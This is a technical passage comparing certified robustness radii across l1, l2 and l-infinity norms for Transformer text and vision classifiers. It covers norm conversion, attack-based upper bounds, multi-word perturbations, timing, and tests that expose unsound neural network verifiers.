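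| SST, 3 layers | 1.031 / 7.877 (13%) | 0.173 / 0.590 (29%) | 0.014 / 0.101 (13%) |

Adding layers shrinks the certified radii by similar factors in every norm, so the ratios between norms change little. From one layer to three, the Yelp radii fall by a factor of 6 to 7 and the SST radii by a factor of about 2.6. On the one-layer Yelp model, the l1 radius is 3.7 times the l2 radius, and the l2 radius is 11 times the l-infinity radius. On the SST models, the first ratio is about 6 and the second is about 12 to 13.

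Random coefficients would give similar ratios. For a fixed linear bound with coefficients w, the l1 radius divided by the l2 radius is ‖w‖₂/‖w‖∞, and the l2 radius divided by the l-infinity radius is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If w has 256 independent normally distributed entries, the first ratio is about 5.2 and the second about 12.8.

This comparison assumes that the embeddings have 256 coordinates. Shi and colleagues give 256 as the hidden size and no separate figure for the embeddings, but the word distances are consistent with 256. In d dimensions, the l1 norm of a vector is at most √d times its l2 norm. On the two-layer Yelp model, the average l1 distance to the nearest label-flipping word is 14.0 times the average l2 distance, so the embeddings must have at least 196 coordinates.

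One might expect the coefficients to look random because the axes of an embedding space have no fixed meaning. If every embedding were rotated and an extra linear layer undid the rotation, the classifier's output for every sentence would stay the same. The l2 radius would also stay the same, but the l1 and l-infinity radii would generally change. For text, the l1 and l-infinity radii therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Images have a natural choice of axes, since each axis is the brightness of a pixel.

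However, the random model does not predict the ratio of the l2 to the l-infinity radius in wider networks. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF on three-layer models with widths from 128 to 512. If the coefficients were normally distributed, the ratio would double over that range, from 9 to 18, but the measured ratio stays between about 9 and 10 on both datasets.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective dimension of a gradient as the square of its l1 norm divided by the square of its l2 norm. The result is 1 if only one coordinate matters and r if r coordinates matter equally. Applying this measure to the ratios of average radii gives roughly 80 to 100 dimensions at every width, so the number of coordinates that affect the bound seems to grow little as models get wider. The thousands of coordinates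 in a large language model's embeddings are therefore not enough reason to extrapolate the ratios of 4 and 11 to it.

### Converting a certificate to another norm

Because the balls are nested, an l-infinity certificate also holds in l2 and l1 at the same radius, and an l2 certificate in l1. In the opposite direction, the radius shrinks:

l1 radius r implies r/√d in l2 and r/d in l-infinity

l2 radius r implies r/√d in l-infinity

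Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, derive an l2 radius from an l1 radius by dividing it by √d, where d is the number of input values. They apply this to a published l1 radius of 4 for images with 3,072 colour values and get an l2 radius of only 0.072, about half of 36/255, the smallest l2 radius they study. Their text gives d as 32√3, which is the square root of 3,072, but their division is correct if 32√3 is read as √d.

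The same rules convert the average radii for the one-layer Yelp model:

| Certificate | Implied in l1 | Implied in l2 | Implied in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 radius of 1.809 | 1.809 | 0.113 | 0.007 |
| l2 radius of 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.030 |
| l-infinity radius of 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The l-infinity certificate alone guarantees an l2 radius of 0.043, about a tenth of the direct l2 radius, and an l1 radius about 1/42 of the direct l1 radius. The l2 certificate converts best, giving 27 per cent of the direct l1 radius and 70 per cent of the direct l-infinity radius. A separate run in each norm is better, but if a verifier can run in only one, l2 is a reasonable choice for this model.

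The table also shows why a larger radius is not necessarily a stronger guarantee. If a perturbation changes a single coordinate, the l1 certificate allows a change of up to 1.809 and the l-infinity certificate only 0.043. If it changes all 256 coordinates by the same amount, the l-infinity certificate allows up to 0.043 in each, the l2 certificate 0.030 and the l1 certificate 0.007.

### How close the radii come to the true ones

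The first table gives each certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest label-flipping word, and this share is largest in l2. On the one-layer Yelp model, it is 48 per cent in l2, 27 per cent in l-infinity and 13 per cent in l1. These figures do not show that CROWN-BaF is nearly four times looser in l1 than in l2.

Word substitution may give loose upper bounds on the l1 and l-infinity radii. Replacing a word changes nearly all the coordinates of its embedding. On this model, the nearest label-flipping words are on average 13.9 away in l1 and 1.005 in l2, a ratio of 13.8 when the largest possible ratio is 16. The worst l1 change to a linear function moves a single coordinate, but probably no word in the vocabulary differs from the original in just one coordinate, so the true l1 radius may be far below 13.9. An l-infinity attack can also do more than word substitution, because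 it can change every coordinate by the full radius, while a typical word changes a few coordinates a lot and most of them less.

Suppose the margin were exactly linear with normally distributed coefficients, and the nearest label-flipping word lay in the worst l2 direction, just across the decision boundary. The true radii would then be about 5.2 in l1, 1.0 in l2 and 0.079 in l-infinity. The certified radii would be 35, 48 and 55 per cent of these, so the l-infinity certificate would look tightest.

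When the upper bounds come from changing words, even a perfect verifier would certify a different share of the upper bound in each norm. If the coefficients and the word's change both look like random normal vectors, the l1 and l-infinity shares should each be about 41 per cent of the l2 share. On the SST models, both are 44 to 47 per cent, close to what geometry alone would produce. On Yelp, the l1 share is 25 to 29 per cent of the l2 share, and the l-infinity share is 49 to 60 per cent. A few unusually large coefficients could explain this, since they would lower the true l1 radius as well as the certified one. Looser relaxation in l1 could also contribute, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

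A fair comparison needs an attack designed for each norm. Each attack should search the whole embedding space, which the certificate also covers, and use the same number of steps and restarts. The step directions from Croce and Hein work here once the pixel limits are removed. They use the few coordinates with the largest gradients in l1, the gradient itself in l2, and the signs of the gradient in l-infinity. After each step, the attack should bring the total change back inside the ball if it has left it. A quick first test in l1 is to move each coordinate alone, up and down, until the label flips. With 256 coordinates, this takes 512 line searches.

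The word search provides a good starting point for all three. The margin is positive at the original embedding and zero or negative at the label-flipping word, so it reaches zero on the line between them. Bisecting that line gives a label-flipping point closer to the original, which lowers the upper bound in every norm. A label-flipping point found by one attack also gives an upper bound in the other norms, so the final bound in each norm should be the smallest distance to any point found.

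Upper bounds found by attacks can be too high. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of an l-infinity ball while resisting attacks elsewhere in the ball. They kept 206 such points that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In one small vision Transformer, the hidden points were on average 0.0007 from the decision boundary, in a ball of radius 0.2. A low ratio of certified to attacked radius can therefore mean that the verifier is loose, the attack is weak, or both.

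A certified radius can be useful even when it is well below the true one. Shi and colleagues used their l2 radii to rank the words in 100 SST sentences by importance, assuming that the model is more sensitive to changes in important words. They divided each radius by the length of the word's embedding and compared the ranking with human sentiment labels. Each word was scored from 0 for neutral to 2 for strongly positive or negative. The words with the smallest relative radii scored 0.57 on average, and those with the largest scored 0.01. The corresponding averages for the words ranked most and least important were 0.47 and 0.40 when ranking by gradient, and 0.45 and 0.24 when ranking by distance to the nearest label-flipping word. At least in l2, certified radii on a one-layer model give some information about which words matter.

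### Several words and whole images

Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to sentences with two to five perturbed words. They chose the words with the smallest individual radii in each sentence, because an attacker would probably target those. The models have three layers and a width of 128. The first row gives the average over all single words, so the drop from one word to two is partly due to choosing words with smaller radii.

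| Perturbed words | SST: l1 | SST: l2 | SST: l-infinity | Yelp: l1 | Yelp: l2 | Yelp: l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.749 | 0.337 | 0.034 | 0.755 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.294 | 0.070 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.0058 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 0.0046 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.022 | 0.0040 |

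These radii come from GaLileo, whose printed softmax bounds are not sound for every range of scores, so some may be too large.

The printed formula doesn't make clear whether the code gives each word its own ball, but the two-word row helps to settle this. If the two words have similar coefficients, separate balls should leave the l1-to-l2 and l2-to-l-infinity ratios the same as for one word, while a joint ball should raise both by a factor of about √2. On SST, the l1 radius is 5.2 times the l2 radius for one word and 5.3 times for two, and the l2 radius is 9.9 times the l-infinity radius in both cases. The Yelp ratios are also nearly unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues probably used separate balls.

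The certified radii in different norms get closer together as the number of words increases. At five words, the l1 radius is 4.0 times the l2 radius on SST and 2.8 times on Yelp. Most of the change happens between two and three words, where the l1 radius on SST falls by 64 per cent, the l2 radius by 51 per cent and the l-infinity radius by 33 per cent. If the linear bound stayed fixed and the words were equally important, the radius would fall by one third in every norm, so something else must cause the extra loss in l1 and l2. Looser relaxations are one possibility, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

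The same paper reports radii for small vision Transformers trained on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The radii are averaged over 100 correctly classified images.

| Layers | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | l1 / l2 | l2 / l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0096 | 0.0037 | 0.00068 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.00048 | 0.00017 | 0.000032 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.000088 | 0.000029 | 0.0000098 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

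The ratios are well below those for text, although an image has more coordinates than a word embedding. This may be because only a few pixels, such as those along the strokes of a digit, strongly affect the bound. At four layers, the radii are so small that the resolution of the binary search could also distort the ratios.

These certificates guarantee almost nothing about real images. If pixels range from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit grey scale is 0.0039. The two-layer model's average l-infinity and l2 radii are smaller than one step, so no 8-bit image other than the original lies within them. Its average l1 radius allows a total change of two steps across all pixels. With three or four layers, the average radius is smaller than one step in every norm.

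### Computing time

The choice of norm has little effect on running time. The table gives the average number of seconds Zhang and colleagues needed to find one certified radius, including the whole binary search.

| Verifier and model | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-BaF, SST, 3 layers, width 128 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| CROWN-BaF, SST, 12 layers, width 512 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| CROWN-BaF, Yelp, 6 layers, width 384 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 22.8 |
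| DeepT, Yelp, 12 layers | 92.3 | 112.4 | 111.5 |
| GaLileo, vision Transformer, 2 layers | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

The last three rows show some of the largest timing differences in the paper, at most about 30 per cent. No norm is consistently fastest, as l1 is slowest in the third row and fastest in the last two. Differences in the number of search steps could account for much of this variation. By comparison, going from three to twelve layers on SST multiplies the time by about nine to twelve.

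This is expected, because the verifier spends far longer computing coefficients than taking their norm. A user who wants all three certificates has to run the verifier three times, because the relaxations depend on the norm.

### Reading a reported radius

Before comparing radii from two papers, a reader should check whether each word has its own ball or all the words share one. A joint radius r over t words guarantees only r/t per word in l1 and r/√t in l2. The five-word l1 radius of 0.186 on SST applies to each word and so allows a total change of 0.93. A joint radius of 0.186 would be a much weaker result.

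Certified radii also depend on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but makes every radius ten times larger. The ratios between radii in different norms stay the same, so scale affects comparisons between models but not between norms on one model. Dividing each radius by the length of the embedding, as Shi and colleagues did to rank words, removes the effect. Dividing by the distance to the nearest other word also removes it, and shows whether the certified ball contains another word's embedding.

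All the text models in this section omit the division in layer normalisation. Models that keep it have much smaller certified radii, so the two sets of radii are not comparable.

Most of the averages for text come from only ten sentences. Each sentence contributes several words, but their radii are not independent. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF on three further groups of ten Yelp sentences, sorted by length, with a six-layer model. The average l1 radii were 0.018, 0.032 and 0.043, but the ratio of l1 to l2 radii stayed between 3.8 and 4.3. Comparing norms on the same sentences is therefore more reliable than comparing radii from different samples. The smallest radius in each sentence also matters, because an attacker can choose which word to change. On the three-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the smallest l1 radius in a sentence averages 0.152, about half the average over all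 words.

A simple test for unsound code is to run an attack inside the reported radius, in the same norm. If the attack finds a point that flips the label, the certificate is wrong, but the code may still be unsound if it finds nothing. For example, if the correct certified radius is a quarter of the distance to the nearest point that flips the label, a bug could double the reported radius and the ball would still contain no such point.

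A more sensitive test is to run the model on many inputs from the ball and check whether every query, score and attention weight stays within its claimed bounds. A violation exposes an error even if the final prediction never changes. ACT, a verifier in the competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, includes such a check.

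### Tests of the verifiers themselves

Running several verifiers on the same problem exposes some errors, but disagreement alone does not show which verifier is right. In the 2026 competition, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision Transformer benchmark. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. Up to 77 of ACT's proofs therefore have no support from another tool, though they may be correct. One reason for caution is that, according to Zhou and colleagues, the verifier Marabou also reported complete success on a vision Transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, and its results later turned out to be unsound.

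Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples expose such errors. On two small vision Transformers with ten planted counterexamples each, the 2023 version of Marabou classified 19 of the 20 unsafe inputs as robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced no false results on these models, but they did on some convolutional networks, because the auto_LiRPA library, which both use, treated the windows in an averaging layer as if they never overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

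In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues built 225 problems that are provably robust. In 17 of them, a softmax attention layer has score gaps so large that the highest-scoring token in each row cannot change anywhere in the perturbation ball. They bound how far the attention output can move and set the margin larger than the resulting change in class scores. Another 18 use linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler formula, and give one token most of the weight. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified all 35 attention problems, PyRAT certified the 17 with softmax, and Marabou and nnenum did not support either kind.

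For some ReLU networks without attention, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact l-infinity radius by integer programming. When they set ε to 0.999 times this radius, several verifiers wrongly reported that the network was not robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. In separate tests with ε just above the exact radius, a bug made one popular verifier report unsafe inputs as robust, which is a more dangerous error. The developers have fixed the bug. Tests close to the exact radius can reveal small errors that an attack inside a loose certified radius would miss.

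Ladner and colleagues no longer allow any numerical tolerance on the inputs of a counterexample, because it enlarges the region and can make a robust problem appear unsafe. Tolerance needs extra care in l1 and l2, because an error of τ in each of d coordinates can add up to dτ in l1 and √d τ in l2. For an MNIST image, a tolerance of one millionth per pixel can add up to 0.00078 in l1, about nine times the average l1 radius of the four-layer vision Transformer. A checker should therefore compute the norm of the whole perturbation, preferably in double precision.

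The attention problems from Troxell and colleagues and all of Zhou and colleagues' problems use l-infinity balls. They would not detect a verifier that wrongly applies one dual norm to several separate balls, because that mistake has no effect in l-infinity. Developers of l1 and l2 verifiers therefore need their own tests. The integer-programming method extends directly to l1, since the l1 distance can also be written with linear constraints. An l2 version needs a solver that accepts a quadratic objective. Both versions would cover ReLU networks but not softmax. Developers could adapt the 17 softmax problems to test attention by recomputing how far the scores and outputs can move within an l1 or l2 ball.
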